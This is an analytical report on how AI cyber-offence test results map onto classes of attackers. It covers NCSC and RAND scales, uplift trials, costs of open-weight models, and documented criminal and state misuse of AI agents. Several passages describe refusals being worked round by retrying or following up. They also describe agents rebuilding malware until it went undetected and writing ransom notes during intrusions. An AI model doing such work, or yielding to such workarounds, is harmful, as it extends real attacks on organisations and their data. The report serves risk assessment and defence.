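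Because novices start from a low base, AI can improve their results by a larger factor than a skilled group's and still leave them much less dangerous. Suppose AI raises the share of a novice's scam emails that work from 1% to 4%, and a skilled group's share from 20% to 30%. The novice's success rate has quadrupled and the group's has risen by only half, but the group's emails still work more than seven times as often.

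At the time, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, which AISI's capture-the-flag tasks don't test. It expected AI to help least with moving between machines, which makes up much of the work in AISI's ranges. By December 2026, two models could do that work unaided in Zero Energy. The NCSC's ratings are therefore a poor guide to current models, though this result doesn't refute the forecast, which ran only to 2025 and assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI.

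The ratings are also analysts' judgements, based partly on classified intelligence. The NCSC did not attach numbers to "moderate" or "significant", so outsiders cannot check the ratings against AISI's percentages.

### How the NCSC's view has changed

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, kept roughly the same classes of attacker but had no table. The NCSC judged that only highly capable states, with enough money, good training data and expertise, could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. Skilled criminals would find ways around the safeguards on those models and sell the result as a service, which would again help novices "from a low base".

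The NCSC had also changed its view of where AI would matter most, from social engineering in 2024 to finding and exploiting software flaws in 2025. AISI's tasks test the latter much more directly, so the tier scores became more relevant to the official threat assessment.

The NCSC thought it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and said skilled people would have to stay involved. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35% on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. Zero Energy makes that estimate look low, but it didn't test a full end-to-end attack, because AISI chose the target and gave the models a machine on the network.

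On 1 December 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in a post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the results a significant step up in capability, but warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British business networks. Those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic defences, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework would be most exposed. The agency also said defenders could probably detect such attacks.

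In those passages the NCSC sorts potential victims by how well they defend themselves, rather than sorting attackers by class. That fits the evidence better, since a range test shows what a model can do to a network but not who would use it. Who would use the models becomes relevant again once they spread. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

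A further assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028, as does the agency's annual review, published in November. According to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations and attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure.

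### RAND's five levels of operation

RAND, an American research organisation, built a scale with much more exact definitions. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues asked how well an AI company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. That depends on who is trying to steal them, so the report defines five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. Each is a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind one operation.

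| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, broadly capable in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Some infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
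| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or existing access | Criminal syndicates, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

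The person at OC1 and the person at OC2 have the same skill but different amounts of time, money and equipment, so a test of skill could not distinguish them. From OC1 to OC5, the number of people rises a thousandfold and the budget rises a millionfold. OC4 and OC5 operations also use people who recruit human sources or break into buildings.

RAND's levels describe operations, and one attacker can run operations at several levels. A state agency might run an OC2 operation against a target it cares little about, and a criminal group might spend a few days on an untargeted attack that counts as OC1.

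The levels combine skill and money, which made sense when skilled people were the main expense, but AI models weaken that connection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so an OC1 budget would pay for five such runs and an OC2 budget for 59. Someone with $1,000 could in principle buy technical work that used to require a well-paid team. That person would still lack infrastructure, colleagues and access to the target, and RAND's table has no row for an operation with expert technique but a hobbyist's resources and access.

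### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, include a method that separates skill from the other requirements. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score each one for "attack potential", the effort it would take. They give points for five factors and add them up. The general table in the 2022 edition of the evaluation manual is as follows:

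| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
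| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms and protocols and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" means different steps of the attack need experts in different fields. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product they need. An attack can't count as having unlimited opportunity if the attacker risks detection during access.

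A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out the attack. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

Suppose an attack takes up to a month and needs an expert, restricted documents, moderate access and specialised equipment. Now suppose a model supplies all the expertise, so a layman can carry out the attack, and nothing else changes.

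| Factor | With an expert | With a layman |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to a month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge: restricted | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity: moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 21 (High) | 15 (Moderate) |

Removing the need for an expert takes away 6 of the attack's 21 points and moves it down one band. Because the bands vary in width, losing 6 points can move other attacks down two bands. An attack that scored 25 would drop from Beyond High to Moderate.

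Expertise is worth at most 8 of the 57 possible points on this scale, while time is worth up to 19. If the model also cut the work from a month to a day, the total would fall to 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. A director who uses this method should therefore pay as much attention to a model's speed as to whether its skill counts as expert.

The model may also not belong under expertise. The manual wasn't written with AI agents in mind, and an evaluator could reasonably count a model that few people can get as specialised equipment. If the attack had needed only standard tools before, expertise would fall by 6 points and equipment would rise by 4, so the total would drop by 2. Once anyone could download an equally capable model, it would count as standard equipment and the total would drop by another 4, so the spread of open-weight models would lower the score more than the original breakthrough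 did.

The points are conventions, and they probably understate the importance of skill in some cases. Adding them up implies that lacking one thing makes an attack harder by a fixed amount, whatever else the attacker has. But a layman with plenty of time and equipment may be unable to carry out an attack that needs an expert, in which case supplying the expertise makes the attack possible. The manual acknowledges part of this problem by noting that the factors aren't independent and that expertise can sometimes substitute for time.

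### What a practitioner score leaves out

A security tester at a bank with six years' experience might have the skill to solve most of AISI's practitioner tasks but never have attacked anyone without permission. To hold a retailer to ransom, the tester would need several things besides skill, and an AI model supplies some of them better than others.

The first thing attackers need besides skill is intent. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals, though highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Goals also determine who gets attacked, so a power company and an online shop could face equally skilled attackers and still have very different risks. In a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency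 had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that about three quarters had links to states.

Money matters less to attackers than it did, at least for the technical work. In 2024, the NCSC listed expertise, equipment, time and finance as crucial to advanced uses of AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the NCSC was describing attackers who combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Attackers still have to pay for the parts of the operation that a model doesn't do.

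One of those parts is infrastructure. The bank's tester would need servers that investigators couldn't trace, both to control the retailer's machines and to receive stolen data. In a capture-the-flag task, AISI provides the agent's machine and nobody tries to trace it. RAND treats infrastructure as a separate requirement at every level, and it is one of the few differences between OC1 and OC2.

The tester would also need organisation. In a ransom operation, somebody has to negotiate with the victim and turn the payment into spendable money. A language model could write the negotiating messages, but it can't easily replace a trusted contact who launders money.

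The tester then has to get in. Constantin reports that 88% of the incidents the NCSC studied at large organisations began through a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account or a remote service. A practitioner task may test the ability to exploit an application flaw, but phishing depends on deceiving a real employee, and using a valid account depends on already having someone's login. Access may become the scarcest requirement when the target is well protected. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and insiders.

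A model helps attackers most with patience. In its November post, as Martin describes it, the NCSC credits AI hacking tools with searching exhaustively and learning instantly from failure. An agent will try a thousand dull possibilities where a person would give up. However, a spy agency needs a different kind of patience, the willingness to hold access for months without using it. A stronger model doesn't supply that willingness, because it comes from a decision about goals.

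Martin reports that the NCSC finds current tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be designed with more emphasis on stealth.

How much the noise matters depends on whether the attacker minds being caught. A ransomware gang announces itself to the victim anyway, and if it works from a country that won't arrest its members, it mainly needs to finish before anyone responds. A spy agency that wants to read a ministry's email for two years would lose most of the operation's value once someone noticed. The bank's tester, who lives within reach of the police, has the most to lose. A noisy agent could therefore suit the gang quite well but be nearly useless to the other two.

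### The tiers beside the attacker scales

AISI has not published a mapping from its tiers to any of these scales, so the one below is based on comparing the definitions. "Skill only" means the tier fits the skill part of a definition but does not cover the rest.

| AISI tier | Common Criteria expertise | Common Criteria total | NCSC class (2024) | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Layman, or slightly above | No match | Less-skilled attackers, skill only | No match |
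| Apprentice | Proficient, roughly | No match | No match | OC1 or OC2, skill only |
| Practitioner | Proficient or expert | No match | Organised crime and capable states, skill only | OC1 to OC3, skill only |
| Expert | Expert, in at least one field | No match | No match | No match |

Only the Common Criteria expertise column comes close to matching the institute's grades, because it is the only one that also describes skill alone. The match is still inexact, since "proficient" means familiar with one type of product, while an apprentice has one to three years in the profession as a whole.

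No tier corresponds to a single Common Criteria total, because the other four factors can add anywhere from 0 to 49 points. For example, an expert attack that takes an hour on a public system with ordinary tools scores 6, which is rated Basic. A layman's attack that takes seven months and needs sensitive documents scores 26, which is rated Beyond High.

People most want to fill in the expert row, but it has the weakest case for a match. Highly capable states, organised crime groups and companies that sell to states all employ experts, so expertise doesn't identify a single NCSC class. It is an even poorer match for OC4 and OC5, which are defined mostly by staff, money and state support. The two nation-state levels on AISI's 2024 scale would have been the natural matches for OC4 and OC5, but AISI never had tasks for those levels.

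The comparison also fails in the other direction, because strong attackers often use simple methods. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports the NCSC's finding that state-linked hackers often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws that already had a fix. A state agency that can break in with an apprentice's technique has no reason to use an expert's. The tier of the technique used in a real attack is therefore weak evidence of who was behind it.

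### Whether skill is what criminals lack

None of this shows that the director is wrong about ordinary criminals. For many of them, skill may well be the main thing missing.

The NCSC's lowest class of attacker supports this view. Its members already want to attack someone, and because they are opportunistic, they can choose any vulnerable organisation rather than having to break into a particular one. They often don't need to stay hidden for long either. Most of the other requirements are light, which leaves novice skills and limited money as their constraints. The NCSC accordingly expected AI to help this class more than the others at three of the five stages, and as much as the others at a fourth.

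Criminal markets are better evidence, because they show what people will pay for. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments both describe crime "as a service", in which capable groups sell tools to anyone willing to pay. Buyers would have little reason to pay if they could build equally good tools themselves. The NCSC also reported in its 2024 annual review that the spread of advanced intrusion tools was lowering the barrier to entry for criminals and states. This suggests that technical ability had been a significant barrier.

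The same markets also weaken the argument because, if a criminal can already rent skill, a model only makes it cheaper and more convenient. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November 2026 that the tools AI agents were using gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, though it still described an uplift from speed, thoroughness and low cost. On that account, there would be more attacks, but of familiar kinds.

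How many more victims an attacker can extort with a model's help depends on what limits that attacker. Suppose a gang can break into 20 companies a month but has only enough negotiators to extort five. A model that doubles the break-ins to 40 adds no ransoms, although it may let the gang choose richer victims. With the same model, a novice who could manage to extort one company but lacks the skill to break into any goes from no victims to one. The gang could also extort more companies if a model took over the negotiating, but AISI's hacking tasks would not measure that gain.

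## Which attackers gain from AI in practice

A tier score can't show whether a model would help a novice more than an experienced gang. That takes an uplift study, in which people of different skill levels attempt the same hacking tasks, and researchers have done very few of these. Some work sounds like an uplift study but measures something else. For example, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight attacks that a low-skilled hacker might attempt. It tests whether models will assist with the attacks, not whether novices do better with that assistance.

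### AISI's trial with novices

In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI said it expected to compare how well "less-sophisticated actors" complete cyber tasks with AI models and with only the internet. It later commissioned RAND to run a trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that ended in a complete attack. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the others had no AI.

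Some participants were novices and others were "technical", a group that included people with some cybersecurity background. None were experts, so the trial covers roughly AISI's two lowest tiers and people below them.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences, including these two, could be due to chance. The standard error of a difference between two completion rates shows why:

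standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them. If 58% of those novices finished with AI and 40% without, the uplift is 18 points, with a standard error of 11 points and a rough 95% range of −4 to 40 points. The 13-point gap in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain. With groups of equal size, a trial would need more than 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gain more than technical participants, or that they gain nothing.

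Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without helping them equally at every later step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices starting capture-the-flag practice, similarly found that an AI agent framework helped beginners by giving them a structure to follow. This kind of help would bring more people into hacking than it would turn into successful attackers, because attackers must finish the whole chain to succeed.

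Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures aren't statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain in speed would be larger.

The models' safeguards also reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about one in five of all participants with AI) needed three or more follow-ups to get past the refusal. An attacker using a model without safeguards wouldn't lose time to refusals.

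### A study that included experts

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, compared 24 novices with 24 experts at reverse engineering. Each person analysed two programs, with a model's help on one of them, chosen at random. The participants could read the code but not run it, and they wrote an explanation of how to get the flag. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the study then measured:

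understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

With a model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. The experts' rate did not change significantly. Novices with a model were no longer measurably slower than experts, but with only 24 people in each group, a moderate gap could easily have been missed.

A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that more novices could have got the flag. Someone who scores 3 points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04 points per minute, and someone who scores the same 3 points in 43 minutes has a rate of 0.07. The second person was about half an hour faster but still doesn't understand most of the program.

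The study's labels also differ from AISI's. Its "novices" averaged two years of experience in reverse engineering and its "experts" averaged six, which would make them apprentices and practitioners on AISI's scale. The study therefore suggests that a model can bring an apprentice closer to a practitioner at one skill. It provides no evidence about the data analyst in AISI's lowest tier or the ten-year veteran in its highest.

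The results suggest why the experts gained so little. The 2024 models correctly named 85% of standard algorithms, compared with 66% for people, but were no better than people on the rest of the code. An experienced analyst probably recognises most standard algorithms anyway and spends the time on the unusual parts. Some experts did worse because a model had reported a vulnerability that didn't exist.

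Results from a large hacking contest are harder to interpret. In the contest, 958 human teams competed against 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Hack The Box, the training company behind the contest, still told security managers that the advantage "compounds with skill".

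Both descriptions could be fair, because the same gain in percentage points gives a smaller ratio when the starting rate is higher. Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a gain of 11 points and a ratio of 1.69. If weaker teams had gone from 5% to 16%, they would also have gained 11 points, but their ratio would be 3.2. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been keener or better organised.

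### Handing the whole job to an agent

People in these studies mostly used AI as an assistant, and its usefulness depended on what they asked. Tang and colleagues surveyed 41 contestants at the 24-hour university contest and recorded how 38 of them used a chat assistant. Most said beforehand that they would work with the assistant by trial and error, but during the contest the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution.

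Contestants with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, while experienced AI users succeeded in 62%. When the less experienced users gave the assistant the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, the success rate fell to 13%.

Experience with AI seemed to make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Among contestants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those who lacked both solved at most one challenge. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges contestants had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had also practised hacking more. That first group also seems to have had only 11 people, judging by the percentages, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

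The agent that finished second on the human scoreboard needed only about four hours of running time and $95 of model use. It ran on a Claude model that contestants could also choose in the chat assistant. Much of what held contestants back was therefore probably how they used the model: what they asked, what context they gave and when they gave up.

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND then found the same thing with newer models. They gave the trial's three attack chains to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. A few months earlier, people with up to eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had almost never solved the harder chains.

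No novices took part in the retest, so it isn't an uplift study. At least one run was also easier than it should have been, because the model found and used progress that a different model had left on the target. Still, a novice who managed to install the agent would probably have succeeded with it. The more of the job a person hands to a model, the better the model's unaided score predicts what that person can achieve. AISI's tests of models alone may now be a better guide to what novices with agents can do than the trial it commissioned, which used older models as chatbots.

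The same isn't true for experts, who can correct an agent's mistakes and choose better targets for it. None of these studies gave experts a 2026 agent, so how much experts gain from current models is largely unknown.

### What real attackers have done with models

Investigators' reports describe people who intended harm, but they have no comparison group. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used its model Claude to develop several kinds of ransomware and sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person seemed unable to make working malware without AI. This is the clearest known case of a model supplying a skill that an attacker lacked. The buyers also gained, even if they never used a model. The cheapest package would have fitted within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest level of operation.

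In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a lone extortionist used Claude Code to break into networks and steal data, potentially from at least 17 organisations in a month. The operator had given the agent a file of preferred methods and so already knew something about hacking. Claude mainly did work that would otherwise have needed a team. It also analysed victims' finances to set ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic did not report any sums paid. AISI's tasks don't test this business side of extortion.

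In 2026, Amazon's investigators described a much less capable attacker who had broken into organisations in dozens of countries through their internet-facing firewalls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that the attacker's scripts looked AI-generated, and that the attacker asked a model for a step-by-step plan when the existing tools couldn't reach further systems. The attacker got deep into several networks and stole password databases, but moved on to easier targets when defences were stronger, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*. Amazon concluded that AI had given this person efficiency and scale rather than deeper skill.

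State-backed groups have used models too. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025. Claude Code did most of the work, and people stepped in at only a few key moments. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found that the group used no more techniques than many medium-risk attackers. What set it apart was its scaffold, which connected ordinary security tools to the model and let the model carry out one stage of the attack after another. Anyone can now download software that does much of this.

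Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers later cases. One is a Russian espionage operation whose targets included Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This is a counterexample to the NCSC's finding that the AI tools in current use are noisy and easy to detect, because a skilled group used AI specifically to stay hidden. The group's own experts could presumably have done the same work, but more slowly.

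The same report describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. In one intrusion, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in 34 hours. Despite using AI, one of the criminals carelessly exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

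Investigators don't grade attacks by AISI's tiers. The last column below is a rough judgement from comparing their descriptions with the tier definitions.

| Attacker | Skill without AI | Nearest tier for the technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Low | Apprentice to practitioner |
| Lone extortionist, 2025 | Unclear, but had methods of their own | Apprentice to practitioner |
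| State-backed group, 2025 | Probably high | Practitioner |
| Firewall attacker, 2026 | Low | Apprentice |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | High | Practitioner, with some expert work |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Mixed | Practitioner |

The two low-skilled attackers did work above their own level, but nothing in the descriptions suggests that either did expert work. They did most of the damage by repeating moderately difficult work against many victims. A company worried about such attackers has more reason to track how cheaply and reliably models complete apprentice and practitioner tasks than whether they have solved another expert task.

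Anthropic goes further, concluding from its 2026 cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The ransomware seller's case supports this quite well. Amazon's case supports it less, because the attacker's low skill became clear as soon as a target had decent defences. But all these cases involved weaker models than the best now available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its September report covers.

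### Why known cases are a biased sample

An attack becomes a known AI case only if somebody notices it, finds out that a model was involved, and decides to publish. Each step misses some kinds of attackers more often than others. Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and its developer catches 10% of the novices but only 2% of the experts, who hide better. The developer would know of 90 novices and 2 experts, so experts would make up about 2% of the known cases but 10% of all cases.

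Publication can bias the evidence the other way, toward skilled attackers, because a state espionage campaign makes a better case study than a novice's broken malware. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Measuring how often AI turns a novice into an attacker would require counting the novices who tried, failed and gave up, but they almost never appear in published cases. A company can also investigate only what happens on its own service, so it can't detect or ban someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

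The largest published sample avoids some of these problems by covering many accounts. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. According to Anthropic's summary, the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

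The selection of accounts probably makes this look like stronger evidence that skill has stopped mattering than it is. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Unskilled people who did little of interest would often have left too little detail, and their absence would make skill and risk look less related than they are. The score is also Anthropic's judgement of how worrying an account was, and it doesn't measure what the person would have achieved without Claude.

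The study is more useful for showing what attackers wanted from a model. About 67% used Claude to write malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, which is a large part of what AISI's ranges test, but these attackers had some of the highest risk scores. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, partly because more attackers of low and medium skill were using the model inside live networks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

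### Access and price

An AI capability helps attackers only if they can get access to it, and the developers of closed models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. These measures seem to stop beginners more than others. In the university contest, Tang and colleagues found that 91% of the errors caused by safeguards came from people with little AI experience, one of whom had asked outright for a target's social security number. Experienced criminals can get access in other ways. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks, at someone else's expense, to attack other organisations.

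Attackers don't need to steal anything to use an open-weight model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. When AISI tested two such models in July 2026, safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. If safeguards mostly hold back beginners, beginners have the most to gain from models without them.

AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from its narrow tasks and the higher one from its ranges. The open-weight models were also much cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

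| Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag on narrow tasks | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's real costs could differ. The comparison also leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed. On long attacks, a low price can be misleading, because an attacker who needs the whole attack to work gains little from a run that stops early. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro got less far than the closed model it matched on narrow tasks.

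Price matters most to attackers who try many targets. A spy agency that wants one ministry's email won't care whether a task costs $12.50 or 28 cents. But for an opportunist who tries one such task against each of 10,000 companies, the total falls from $125,000 to $2,800, which one person could afford. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models and not only the most capable ones, and this drop in price may be why.

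The lag is less reliable as a forecast. AISI measured it against closed models released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in capability it had seen. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. If they did, a model as capable as those two would become available for anyone to download some time between August and November 2026.

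## Methods that connect test results to attackers explicitly

Readers of a tier score have to work out for themselves which attackers it concerns. Some researchers have tried to write that reasoning down so others can check it. They start with an attack, estimate what each part costs or how often it succeeds, and then ask how a model's test results would change those estimates.

### Pricing the stages of an attack

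In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a few expensive stages keep most people from attempting advanced attacks, and that the main danger is therefore a model that makes those stages cheap.

They used records of real incidents, including more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, to choose seven typical types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type.

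To check these, ten offensive security experts at Google priced 13 famous attacks since 2010, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each stage, they estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, plus direct costs such as hardware. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

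| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malware or exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using the flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery (getting the malware to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
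| Installation (securing lasting access) | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are presumably averages over all 13 attacks. They make it possible to estimate what a model would save an attacker:

saving = the stage's share of the cost × the fraction of that stage's cost the model removes

A model that did all the weaponisation for free would cut the cost of the average attack by 36%, while one that did all the installation for free would cut it by only 3%. A model would have to do the five most expensive stages for free to reduce the cost to a tenth.

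The calculation assumes the attacker could already complete every stage at some price. That is reasonable for a state agency or a well-funded gang, which can hire people. A novice who can't build malware doesn't save 36% when a model builds it, because without the model there would have been no attack. Stage costs therefore suit questions about replacement better than questions about uplift for novices. The 13 attacks also had exceptionally high impact, so their costs may not resemble those of ordinary crime.

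The researchers then tested the model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that matched the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and attribution, 30% of those about developing malware, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models of that time mostly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

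They had hoped to give each model a "cost differential score", but they published solve rates and a chart of potential savings by stage. Solve rates don't measure how much an attacker would save. If a model solves 30% of malware tasks, an attacker might avoid 30% of the work, or almost none of it if someone has to check every result. The method also uses human skill as a measure, because experts graded the 50 challenges partly by the skill an attacker would need, much as AISI does.

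Savings by stage can also go out of date quickly. Avoiding detection was Gemini 2.0 Flash's best area in early 2025 but GPT-6 Astra's worst in Irregular's tests. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a security team that planned its 2026 defences around the 2025 results would probably have prepared for the wrong stages.

### Turning a benchmark into a probability

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to estimate harm from test scores by asking experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues first tried this on a single step of one attack, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked an employee of a large American company with a targeted email, and now has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

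The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, the public benchmark with a first solve time for each task. For each one, they asked security experts to suppose that it was the hardest task a model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model. The experts worked in two groups. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their own group and then revised it. After the researchers excluded two people who had misread the question, five experts had estimates for every task:

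| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

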